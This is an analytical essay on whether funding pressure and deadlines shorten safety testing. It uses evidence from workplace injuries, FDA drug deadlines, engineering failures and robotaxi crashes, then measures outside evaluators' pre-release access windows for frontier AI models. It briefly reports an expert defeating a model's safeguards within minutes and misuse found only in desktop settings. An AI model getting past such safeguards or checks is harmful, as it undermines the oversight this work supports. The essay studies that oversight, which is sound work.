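This finding is a reason to track AI developers' fundraising separately from demand for their products. A developer that sells shares gets money for testers without any change in what a week's delay costs, much like a mine that benefits when another mine under the same owner is doing well. When customers are waiting for the next model, each week of testing costs more in lost sales. A study that combined fundraising and demand could find no effect even if each had a strong one, because they could offset each other. However, the mining estimates come from short-term price changes,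 and over several years a developer has more time to hire and train staff than a mine has in one quarter.

### Debt and profit targets

If spare cash improves safety, a shortage should harm it. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) matched injury logs from individual American workplaces to their parent companies' accounts for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6 percent of the average. For injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day, the figure was 6.5 percent. Debt that a company took on later had no such link with injuries, so injuries are less likely to have caused the debt.

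Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link vanished when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace only with itself over time. They then looked at three events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others': the 2004 tax holiday for profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007–08, and large swings in the oil price. The results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would lower injuries by about 8 to 12 percent, with stronger responses at companies that had more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw accept that companies exposed to these events may have differed from others in unobserved ways, but to explain the results, those differences would have to produce the same pattern in three unrelated episodes.

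Cohn and Wardlaw also cite an earlier, smaller study by Filer and Golbe, who found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. They suggest that a company short of money may cut spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. They also cite work on harm to customers, which is closer to the AI case. Airlines with lower operating margins had more serious accidents, and companies with more debt were more likely to recall products.

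None of this evidence is specific to booms, and much of it would apply most strongly in a bust. It matters now because AI companies have borrowed so much and promised to spend so much. A developer can raise record sums and still run short of money if its commitments grow faster. Testing budgets might therefore be most at risk just after the boom, when revenue is lower than expected but companies still have to meet those commitments.

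Publicly traded companies are also under pressure to meet the profit forecasts that financial analysts publish. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found higher injury rates at American companies that met or just beat these forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Magelssen (2017), reporting on the study, puts the difference at roughly 12 percent. The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, changes a manager might make to reach a target late in the quarter.

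The design can't show that the forecast caused the injuries, since companies that repeatedly beat their targets by a small margin may have other things in common. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, by Bradley, Mao and Zhang, however, found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed. Those companies were also more likely to put safety clauses in their chief executives' contracts. The findings are compatible if analysts' attention generally improves safety but a forecast that is only just within reach worsens it.

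Any AI developer with listed shares could face the same pressure. An observer can check whether such a developer's releases cluster in the last weeks of a quarter, and whether the system cards for those releases describe fewer tests than those for its other releases.

### Deadlines in drug review

In 1992 the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for drugs with priority status and 12 months, later 10, for standard drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

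Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn asked in 2008 whether drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later proved more dangerous. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it was withdrawn or received a "black-box" warning, the strongest kind on an American drug label. They originally found such problems in 14 percent of drugs approved near the deadline and 3 percent of others. The FDA pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted omitting four or five warnings but said the agency's own records had missed many more. The corrected rates were 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5 percent of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a handful would change the result noticeably.

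The evidence that the deadline changed when drugs were approved is much firmer. In a follow-up covering 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, Carpenter (2012) estimated the chance of approval in each month of review for drugs still waiting. Once the six-month deadline applied, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped to a twelfth of its peak. Drugs submitted before the law had no peak in the sixth month. For standard drugs, the peak came in month 12 while the deadline was 12 months, then moved to month 10 after the deadline was shortened to 10 months. Differences between the drugs themselves are unlikely to explain a peak that moves with the deadline.

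Researchers still dispute whether the rush harmed patients. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) reanalysed the follow-up with corrected data and additional controls, and found that the link with safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had also written to the journal about the 2008 study, was defending his employer's record, but his criticism can be checked against the data. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues) compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings.

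That last comparison contradicts Carpenter less directly than it seems to, because the law imposed deadlines but also paid for more reviewers. Staff at the FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Better staffing could have made the average review safer while the deadlines made some reviews worse, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Similarly, if an AI developer doubles its testing staff but also commits to fixed launch dates, an average over all its releases might hide problems in the hurried ones.

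Even unofficial deadlines can affect safety. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approve far more drugs in December than in any other month. No rule requires this, and the FDA's financial year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think regulators are trying to finish pending work before the holidays. In both the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects than drugs for the same diseases approved in other months of the same year. The difference was larger in busier Decembers.

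Cohen and colleagues checked whether companies were saving their riskier drugs for a tired regulator by using American application dates to work out when each drug's review was due to end. Drugs due in December were no more dangerous than others, so the risk seems to depend on the month the decision was actually made. Their safety measure is weaker than their timing data because drugs with more users attract more reports of harm. The result held in the American data after adjusting for market size, but doctors and patients report only some of the harm they see. The researchers also can't say whether slower reviews would be better overall, since patients may have benefited from getting the drugs sooner.

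All of this evidence is about regulators under pressure who earned no profit from an approval. An AI developer that chooses its own launch date could postpone it more easily than the FDA could postpone a deadline tied to its fees, but the developer also has more to gain from keeping the date.

### Schedules and success in engineering

The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia described schedule pressure at an agency with too little money. NASA's budget had lost about 13 percent of its purchasing power in a decade. Its managers had committed to launching a major section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004, and some had a screensaver that counted down to the date. Pieces of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on most earlier flights for which pictures existed, and in October 2002 one piece hit a booster. Managers did not formally class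 that strike as an anomaly, a step that would have pushed them to resolve the problem before flying again. Two more shuttles took off before engineers had finished their analysis, and the second was Columbia. Foam broke open Columbia's left wing during launch, and the seven astronauts aboard died on the way back.

Before the Columbia accident, NASA gradually came to accept foam strikes, much as Vaughan describes it accepting damaged seals before Challenger. NASA had changed its procedures after the Challenger inquiry, but it repeated the pattern 17 years later. The Columbia board could establish this because it obtained internal emails and meeting records that no outsider had seen before the accident. It could not estimate how much the launch date added to the risk, because it had only one schedule and one disaster to study.

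In *Structural accidents and their causes* (1977), Sibly and Walker examined four famous bridge collapses: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, the Quebec in 1907 and the Tacoma Narrows in 1940. They argued that engineers build the first examples of a new design cautiously, and that after years of success others make the design longer and lighter, until a force too small to matter in the early bridges destroys a later one.

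The Tacoma Narrows Bridge is the best example of the argument. Its main span was 2,800 feet long, 350 times the depth of the 8-foot girders that stiffened its deck. The Golden Gate Bridge, which opened three years earlier, has a span of 4,200 feet, 168 times the depth of its 25-foot trusses. Tacoma Narrows was strong enough to carry its traffic, but it failed because a moderate wind set its light deck twisting, a danger its designers' calculations did not cover.

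Sibly and Walker studied collapses, so they can't say how many designs engineers trimmed without harm. Many trimmed bridges are still standing, and removing unnecessary steel is part of good engineering. Of their cases, only the Dee Bridge is clearly linked to an investment boom, since it fell during the surge of building that followed Britain's Railway Mania. In their account, the main cause is a record of success, which can build up faster during a boom.

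The bridge examples suggest checking which dangers AI developers' old tests left out, as well as how much testing the developers have cut. A developer could repeat every test that its previous model passed and still miss a danger that matters only in a more capable model.

### The self-driving boom

Self-driving cars are the closest parallel to the present boom, because the product was AI and investment was heavy. The Brookings Institution counted about $80 billion of investment in the field between 2014 and 2017. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test vehicle.

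The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and failed to predict her path. It was not designed to handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for automated driving. Some months earlier, it had also cut the safety operators in each car from two to one, and the operator in this car was looking at her phone.

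The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the immediate cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators as contributing causes. Each of Uber's changes weakened a safeguard that might have compensated for the failure of another, as Rasmussen's account of drift would predict. When Uber resumed testing on public roads nine months after the crash, it put two operators in each car again and kept the car's factory-installed automatic braking on. The theory of neglected risk also predicts a sudden tightening after a disaster.

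In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides at all hours throughout San Francisco. On 2 October a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to the law firm that Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise staff tried to play a video of the crash at the meetings, but connection problems interfered, and they did not mention the dragging.

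California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had intended to deceive them at those meetings. Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report with the federal government, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

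Neither crash shows that the funding boom made self-driving cars less safe. Showing that would require crash rates per mile for many companies, including those that expanded more slowly or had less money. Waymo, which had Alphabet's funding, operated in San Francisco throughout the same period and kept its permits. The Cruise case does show that a company can leave the worst fact out of a mandatory report. Regulators found the omission because there was a video, someone was injured, and a rule required a report.

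### What carries over to AI

Deadline effects should carry over to AI most easily, because they depend on people having a date to meet and not on any property of drugs. The best test follows Carpenter's approach to timing, which is to see whether decisions move when the deadline moves. If a developer brings a launch forward to match a rival's and testing ends earlier by the same number of days, the launch date is determining when testing ends. If testing still ends when planned, or the launch is delayed because of a test result, testing has some influence on the launch date.

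Reporting bias also affects counts of AI incidents, although its direction is less certain. Staff at AI companies can easily find other jobs in a boom, which should make them more willing to report incidents, but many also hold shares that would lose value if they did. The lesson from workplaces is to compare reports with something that is harder to conceal or that someone else records, as Boone and van Ours did with deaths and Charles and colleagues did with inspections.

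Spare money is likely to affect safety at AI developers in the same direction as it affects workplace safety, but not by the same amount. The estimates come from injuries, which are frequent and mostly minor, while AI developers are also trying to prevent rare and very large harms. A count of small harms may be a poor guide to the risk of large ones. Even in workplaces, minor and severe accidents are only loosely connected. In Boone and van Ours's data, a 10 percent higher rate of fatal accidents went with only about 2 percent more non-fatal ones.

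AI has no settled injury rate, and developers release too few leading models for the statistical methods that worked elsewhere. If 15 percent of hurried releases and 5 percent of unhurried ones had serious problems, as in the corrected drug figures, a study would need about 140 releases of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Half a dozen developers would take years to produce that many, and the models would change greatly in the meantime. For now, investigators have to rely more on dates, documents and changes in procedure than on counts of harm.

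Most of these studies also depended on legally required filings. The table shows which findings concern booms and how close AI comes to having the same kind of records.

| Evidence | Boom or pressure | Records behind it | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage denials (Dell’Ariccia and colleagues) | Boom | Every application and its outcome | Releases that developers delayed or cancelled, mostly unpublished |
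| Metal mines (Charles and colleagues) | Short booms in demand | Quarterly injury reports and government inspections | Reports by external evaluators, for some models |
| Accidents across countries (Boone and van Ours) | Booms and slumps | Accident counts, with deaths as a check | Harms too public to hide |
| Debt and injuries (Cohn and Wardlaw) | Pressure | Injury logs matched to company accounts | Accounts of listed companies, without the injury logs |
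| Profit forecasts (Caskey and Ozel) | Pressure | Workplace injury data and analysts' forecasts | Release dates compared with the ends of quarters |
| Drug deadlines (Carpenter) | Pressure | Dates of application and approval, later warnings | Release dates, but seldom the date the final checkpoint was ready |
| Columbia | Pressure, with a shrinking budget | Internal records opened by an official inquiry | Internal records, usually closed |
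| Bridge collapses | Long success; one case in a boom | Designs and accident inquiries | System cards for successive models |
| Uber and Cruise | Boom, without a comparison group | Crash reports, video and official investigations | Developers' own incident reports |

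## Measuring the time between testing and release

Developers seldom publish the date on which a model's final version was ready for testing, so an observer can't time their tests the way Carpenter timed drug reviews. The nearest substitute is the outside testers' access window, since these testers sometimes state when a developer gave them access. This window leaves out much of the testing; Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026). The access window is still the part of the time margin that an observer can most easily track from one model to the next.

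### Choosing a start and an end

In November 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR says the evaluation took two weeks, and it published a dated log. OpenAI gave METR an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final. On 12 November it warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November, and OpenAI released the model on 19 November.

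| Clock starts when METR | Business days up to the draft report | Business days before release |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the early checkpoint (4 November) | 9 | 11 |
| Receives what became the final checkpoint (7 November) | 6 | 8 |
| Learns that this checkpoint is final (11 November) | 4 | 6 |
| Learns of the bug (12 November) | 3 | 5 |

The same evaluation lasted between 3 and 11 business days, depending on when the count starts. METR collected most of the results in its report after the bug notice, so 3 to 5 days is a better estimate than two weeks of the time behind those results. METR used the earlier days to set up its tests and question OpenAI about the model. An observer who counts from the first checkpoint for one model and from the final checkpoint for another could find a large change in testing time that didn't happen.

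The end point of the measurement matters as much as the start. Counting to the tester's last result shows how long the tester had to work, while counting from that result to the release shows how long the developer had to act on what the tester found. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the dates that developers and testers have published, and several of them allow the second calculation. OpenAI released o1-preview three days after METR finished testing it, which is long enough to postpone a launch but hardly long enough to retrain a model and test it again. It released GPT-5 six days after METR shared preliminary results. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, finished testing GPT-5.5 on 9 April 2026, two weeks before its release.

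Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 had a much longer gap. METR (2026) dates its observations on the model to 23 September, and Anthropic released it 47 days later, on 9 November. That left plenty of time to respond to a bad result, but also time for the model to change. METR called the version it tested "Model 3 Early". A long gap is reassuring only if the developer says what it did in the meantime and how much the released model differs from the one outsiders tested.

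"Release" also needs a definition. OpenAI gathered feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it launched GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). If the concern is that strangers will misuse a model, the measured interval should end at public release. But an AI agent could damage the systems it works in as soon as the first partner uses it, or even earlier, during internal deployment.

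The measured time between testing and release for GPT-4o depends heavily on which tests are counted. OpenAI gave red-teamers successive versions of the model from early March 2024 and launched it on 13 May, so miclchen puts the red-teaming before launch at about two and a half months. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI had compressed the final safety tests into about a week to keep its launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. Both accounts can be true, because red-teamers can start on an unfinished model, but nobody can run the final tests until the model is nearly finished, and by then the company may have fixed the date. The red-teaming also continued until late June, so counting all of it as pre-release testing would overstate the time by about six weeks.

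A useful record has at least four dates for each tester and model: when the tester received the first checkpoint, when it received the final one, when it delivered its last result, and when the public got the model. An observer can use these dates to work out how much time there was for testing and for acting on the results. If a source gives only a duration, the observer should copy its exact words, because "access for 7 days" and "access 7 days before launch" can describe different amounts of testing.

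### Counting days and recording gaps

Published testing windows mix calendar days with working days. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini lists METR's work as 15 days, while METR wrote that it took "only three weeks". Both are right if the card counts working days. If it counts calendar days, METR had 10 or 11 working days. UK AISI's test of Claude Opus 4.5 began on Thursday 13 November 2025 and lasted 8 days, or 6 working days if Anthropic counted the weekend. For Claude Opus 4.6, the institute had 3 working days. In working days, the window probably fell by half between the two models, whereas the published numbers suggest a fall of nearly two thirds.

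Business days are a better unit than calendar days because the European benchmark uses them and because calendar days overstate the working time in a window that includes a holiday. Business days can still understate testing time, since staff at testing organisations sometimes work through weekends and automated tests can run all night.

Many windows have no published length. METR evaluated Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but neither report (METR, 2026; METR, 2026) gives the number of days. An observer should record both lengths as missing, because dropping these models from the record can badly distort an average. METR reported windows of 10 business days for two Anthropic models in September, so the average without the June models is 10. If each June window had been 3 business days, the average of all four would be 6.5.

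Developers and testers choose which windows to disclose, and a developer has more reason to publish a long window than a short one. miclchen included only models with a stated or approximate duration, and warns that these may not represent the industry. miclchen also compiled the table with an AI model and checked only parts of it, though the entry for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max matches METR's own log.

A missing testing window is different from a window of zero days. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported. The record should show zero days for UK AISI, even though METR had two weeks with the model.

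The entries for GPT-6 and Gemini 4 should stay blank until an observer has read their developers' own documents. Neither model appears in the list of METR evaluation reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. However, the list also omits METR's reports on the Mythos models, so a model's absence doesn't mean that METR had no access to it. The dates on the list can also mislead. METR published its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 4 April 2025, but Anthropic had released the model in February.

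### The Financial Times report

The best-known claim that testing time has shrunk comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report on OpenAI. Eight OpenAI staff and outside testers told the newspaper that they had "just days" for safety evaluations that would normally get several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* puts the testing time at six months for GPT-4 and days for o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. A current tester called the new pace "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

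The newspaper's sources also said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. This testimony from people close to the decisions supports the racing mechanism in a way that dates alone can't. But the eight sources are anonymous and may have been the unhappiest of a larger group. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and many other articles retold the story within days, so a search for evidence turns up a dozen pages that all rest on one investigation.

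OpenAI answered that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee had told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to test one version of a model and release another. OpenAI replied that the versions it tested, called checkpoints, were nearly identical to the ones it released. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report a week later, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's newly updated safety framework.

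The comparison between six months and a few days may partly reflect a difference in what was measured. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but has not stated how long each of them had access. Six months therefore looks like the length of the whole project, while "days" describes the time individual testers had for particular tests on o3. METR had 15 days to test that model. A consistent measure would probably show a smaller drop in testing time, but some drop would likely remain. If testers were still finding dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 after two months, testing lasted at least that long, and every tester in the table below had less than half that time.

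GPT-4 was also a bigger step from its predecessor than many later models, and OpenAI had less experience of testing at the time. Some reduction in testing time was to be expected as testers reused their tools, but neither the newspaper nor the company calculated how much of a reduction that could justify.

### Windows for the same tester and developer

One way to avoid comparing times measured differently is to follow a single tester and a single developer across several models. Three tester-developer pairs have enough published testing windows to show whether the windows got longer or shorter. The last column gives business days up to the end of testing, or up to the day before release where the end of testing is unknown.

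| Tester and developer | Model | Release | Published window | Business days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, OpenAI | o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days | 5 |
| | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days | about 5 |
| | o3 | April 2025 | 15 days, or three weeks | 10 to 15 |
| | GPT-5 | August 2025 | Three weeks | 17 |
| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Two weeks | 9 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | None in METR's report | Missing |
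| UK AISI, Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Access 7 days before launch | 5 at most |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days | about 6 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days | 3 |
| | Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No access before release | 0 |
| METR, Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Mostly a single week | about 5 |
| | Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | None in METR's report | Missing |
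| | Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 10 business days | 10 |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 10 business days | 10 |

The time METR had to test OpenAI's models more than tripled between o1-preview and GPT-5, then fell by about half for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fall is hard to interpret because that model was a modest step beyond GPT-5, and METR assessed it mainly by checking whether it fitted the existing trend. The longest testing period, for GPT-5, came in the summer after the Financial Times report. OpenAI may have been responding to the criticism, or it may have given a flagship model more time than its smaller releases.

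UK AISI's testing windows with Anthropic were short from the start and then shrank. Anthropic described the arrangements for Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround", and UK AISI had no time to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR's windows with Anthropic doubled to 10 business days, for both Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) and Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026).

The UK AISI and METR figures for Anthropic point in opposite directions, so neither set is a fair summary of the company on its own, and an average would hide what happened. Anthropic appears to have cut outside testing as the boom went on if we look only at the UK AISI figures, and to have expanded it if we look only at METR's. It may have shifted its testing from UK AISI to METR, in which case the total could have risen or fallen.

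The UK AISI decline may have little to do with haste. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only selected American organisations could use it, and eWeek reported that the British testers would receive it later. Anthropic would have had little reason to keep ten days for METR if it simply wanted to save time. Anthropic and UK AISI had also been working together shortly before, since Anthropic reported UK AISI's tests of Opus 5 in an attack simulation. They seem to have resumed by November, because *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on UK AISI's testing. Whatever the reason for the decline, it reduced the safety margin, because a tester who gets the model after launch can still find a flaw, but only when people are already using the model.

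The figures also don't fit a general shortage of testers, which should have left METR with the least time when launches were close together. METR published evaluations of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and its observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September. It still had ten days for each of the first two models. However, the number of days doesn't show how many staff METR could spare, and for Mythos 5.1 it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, supplemented by its own tests.

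The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had one week to test each of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, while UK AISI's testing time halved between the two models. SecureBio had 8 calendar days to test GPT-5.5. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on GPT-5, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so observers should record its work separately from that of independent testers.

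All the windows in the table date from after mid-2024, when the investment boom began. The older evidence is too vague to serve as a baseline. Google DeepMind gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, and the published length of GPT-4's testing covers the whole project, not any one tester's access. The windows can therefore help show whether testing time is shrinking as the boom continues, but not whether the boom made it shorter than before.

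Spending on AI rose throughout the period, so if the pressure on testing rose with it, the testing window should have shortened for every pair. For two of the three, the latest published window was longer than the first. That counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which more investment steadily reduces the time outside testers get. It doesn't rule out pressure on particular releases, or on the internal tests that make up most of the work.

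### The benchmark of 20 business days

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, says "at least 20 business days" is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for external evaluations, gives the same number but says it is often necessary for "substantially novel systems". Neither statement shows whether any law requires developers to wait that long.

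Only one testing window in the table, METR's for GPT-5, may have reached the benchmark of 20 business days. OpenAI gave METR its first checkpoint of the model on 10 July 2025 and released the model 20 business days later, on 7 August. METR shared preliminary results after 17 business days, and the published dates don't show whether it kept access until the release. METR's windows of 10 business days in September 2026 are half the benchmark, and UK AISI's 3 days with Opus 4.6 are 15 percent of it. The o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and o3 tests took place before the code existed, so OpenAI could not have ignored it in those cases.

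Longer windows let testers design methods for the particular model, fix faults in their tests and run them again, as Charnock and colleagues point out. According to the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max log, OpenAI reported the bug on METR's seventh business day. A tester with a one-week window would already have finished, perhaps with results from a faulty checkpoint. But longer windows also require the developer's staff to spend more time supervising testers, and may delay the release.

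The benchmark is convenient for comparing models because it stays the same from one to the next, but it is less useful for judging whether a test was adequate. Five days of testing by a team of ten is more work than twenty days by one person, and the code's figure doesn't account for team size. It also doesn't account for the testers' tools, which are the basis of OpenAI's defence.

### Does faster testing make up for less time?

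Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each tester-day has a 1-in-40 chance of finding it, however long the search has already lasted. Finding the flaw then takes 40 tester-days on average. The chance of missing it over T tester-days is (1 − 1/40)^T, or approximately e^(−T/40), which is 78 percent after 10 tester-days and 61 percent after 20.

The figure of 40 is an illustration. It is roughly the number of working days in two months, the time that passed before testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities, but one case can't establish an average. The formula does show how much faster testing must be to make up for a shorter testing period. If automation lets a tester do three days' work in one, then 10 days count as 30, and the chance of missing the flaw falls to 47 percent, lower than after 20 days at the old speed. A developer whose tests really run three times as fast could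 halve its testing time and still have a wider time margin than before.

| Case, for a single tester | Equivalent tester-days | Chance of missing the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 | 78% |
| 20 days | 20 | 61% |
| 10 days at triple speed | 30 | 47% |
| 10 days at triple speed, with 5 lost to set-up and waiting | 15 | 69% |
| 10 days at triple speed, with flaws three times as hard to find | 10 | 78% |
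| Six months, or about 125 working days | 125 | 4% |

The defence is much weaker against the cut that the Financial Times described. A tester would have to work 12.5 times as fast to fit 125 days of testing into 10 days, and 25 times as fast to fit it into 5. Such speeds are possible for tests that software can run and mark by itself, but much less likely for work that involves people. For example, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 5 November and received answers to the most important ones on 10 November. No automation on METR's side could have shortened that wait. If set-up and waiting take up half of a ten-day window, tripling the speed of testing in the other five days reduces the chance of missing the flaw from 88 percent to 69 percent, which is still higher than it would be with 20 full days of testing at the old speed.

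Designing new tests also takes time, so even evaluators with automated tests can run short of it. Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, evaluations and information.

More capable models may have flaws that are harder to find, for instance because a dangerous ability appears only in tasks that last for days. If the average search for a flaw grows from 40 tester-days to 120 at the old testing speed, but tests become three times as fast, testers need as many days as before to keep the same chance of finding it.

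Developers can also argue that a small upgrade needs less testing than a new model. The formula partly supports this. If a model has probability p of containing a new dangerous flaw, the probability of releasing it with that flaw undetected is p × e^(−T/40). Cutting the test from 20 tester-days to 10 leaves this probability unchanged if p is about 22 percent lower. Many upgrades might meet that condition. AEF-1 limits its 20 days to substantially novel systems for a similar reason, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that a basic level of access might suit a minor update.

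Frequent small upgrades can carry more risk over a year than one large release, even if each upgrade is safer. Suppose a developer releases one large model a year with a 20 percent chance of a new flaw and tests it for 20 tester-days. It then has a 12 percent chance of releasing an undetected flaw that year. If it instead releases four upgrades, each with a 10 percent chance of a new flaw and 10 tester-days of testing, the chance of an undetected flaw is about 8 percent per release but 28 percent over the year. Testers may catch an old flaw when they examine the next upgrade, but by then the public will have had the flawed model for months.

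Anthropic's releases in 2026 resemble the second pattern. The company released Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, and Mythos 5.2 in November. An observer should therefore record both the testing window for each model and the total testing time a developer allows over a year. Two windows of 10 business days in one month give METR the same total time as one window of 20 business days, but METR must divide that time between two models.

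OpenAI's defence is plausible for a moderate cut in the testing of a modest upgrade. To justify a cut from months to days, OpenAI would need evidence that testing had become far faster. A developer could measure the gain in speed by running its current automated tests on an old model whose flaws it already knows and comparing the hours they take with the hours the original testers spent.

The dates on which testers find flaws would also help show whether they had enough time. Under the assumptions above, a tester with a ten-day window finds 12 percent of such flaws in the first five days and 10 percent in the last five, so discoveries hardly slow down before the window closes. A tester with 125 days finds 79 percent in the first half and 17 percent in the second. If testers are still finding serious flaws at the same rate when a window closes, they needed longer, whatever their tools.

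## Measuring how much the testing covered and could show

Apollo Research seems to have had more time to test Claude Opus 4.6 than UK AISI did. Apollo received its first checkpoint on 24 January 2026, at least a week before Anthropic released the model, while UK AISI had three working days. Yet UK AISI reported several findings, and Apollo decided it could not give a formal assessment, according to Anthropic's system card. The number of days alone would not show this difference, or how many people did the testing, which dangers they looked for and how much of the model they could examine.

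### A recording sheet for each release

An observer can keep these details on a sheet, with one copy for each tester and release.

| Entry | What to write down | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Business days of red-teaming and of other tests | Treating every short exercise as a hasty one |
| Testers | Number of people and who employs them | Counting the developer's staff or investors as independent |
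| Expert-hours | Hours of skilled human work, with automated runs on a separate line | Adding machine time to human time |
| Risks covered | Each danger, and the setting in which people tested it | Counting three tests of one danger as broad coverage |
| Depth of access | What testers could do with the model, and what the developer told them | Giving one grade to both |
| Version tested | The released version, or an earlier one and how much it differed | Assuming that a late checkpoint is the final one |
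| Conclusion | Whether the test showed a limit, and the range of the estimate | Copying a score without its range |

Expert-hours should be listed separately because automation can inflate the amount of testing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a standard evaluation of about 1,000 automated runs. The runs could in theory finish in a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks because staff have to set up access, repair broken tasks and check suspicious results. Anthropic's main automated audit of Opus 4.6 consisted of about 2,400 investigations, and a developer could double that number without anyone spending more time reading the transcripts.

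Testers often don't report how much human effort went into their tests. METR's summary of its work on Mythos 5 gives the number of tasks, 38, but not the number of testers or the hours they worked. The observer should leave those entries blank and ask for the figures.

A red-team exercise may be short because it succeeded early. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a model whose safeguards an expert defeated in ten minutes. More hours would have added little to the main finding that the safeguards were weak. The sheet should therefore give the total time spent and, if the testers defeated the safeguards, how long that took.

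The entry for risks needs to name the setting as well as the danger. In a small pilot, Anthropic let Opus 4.6 operate a simulated desktop with a word processor and a spreadsheet, and found kinds of misuse that were rare or absent in text conversations. Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the pilot, so the weakness was probably already there when Anthropic released that model. A sheet that listed only "misuse: tested" would have looked complete for both models without showing whether the tests covered desktop use.

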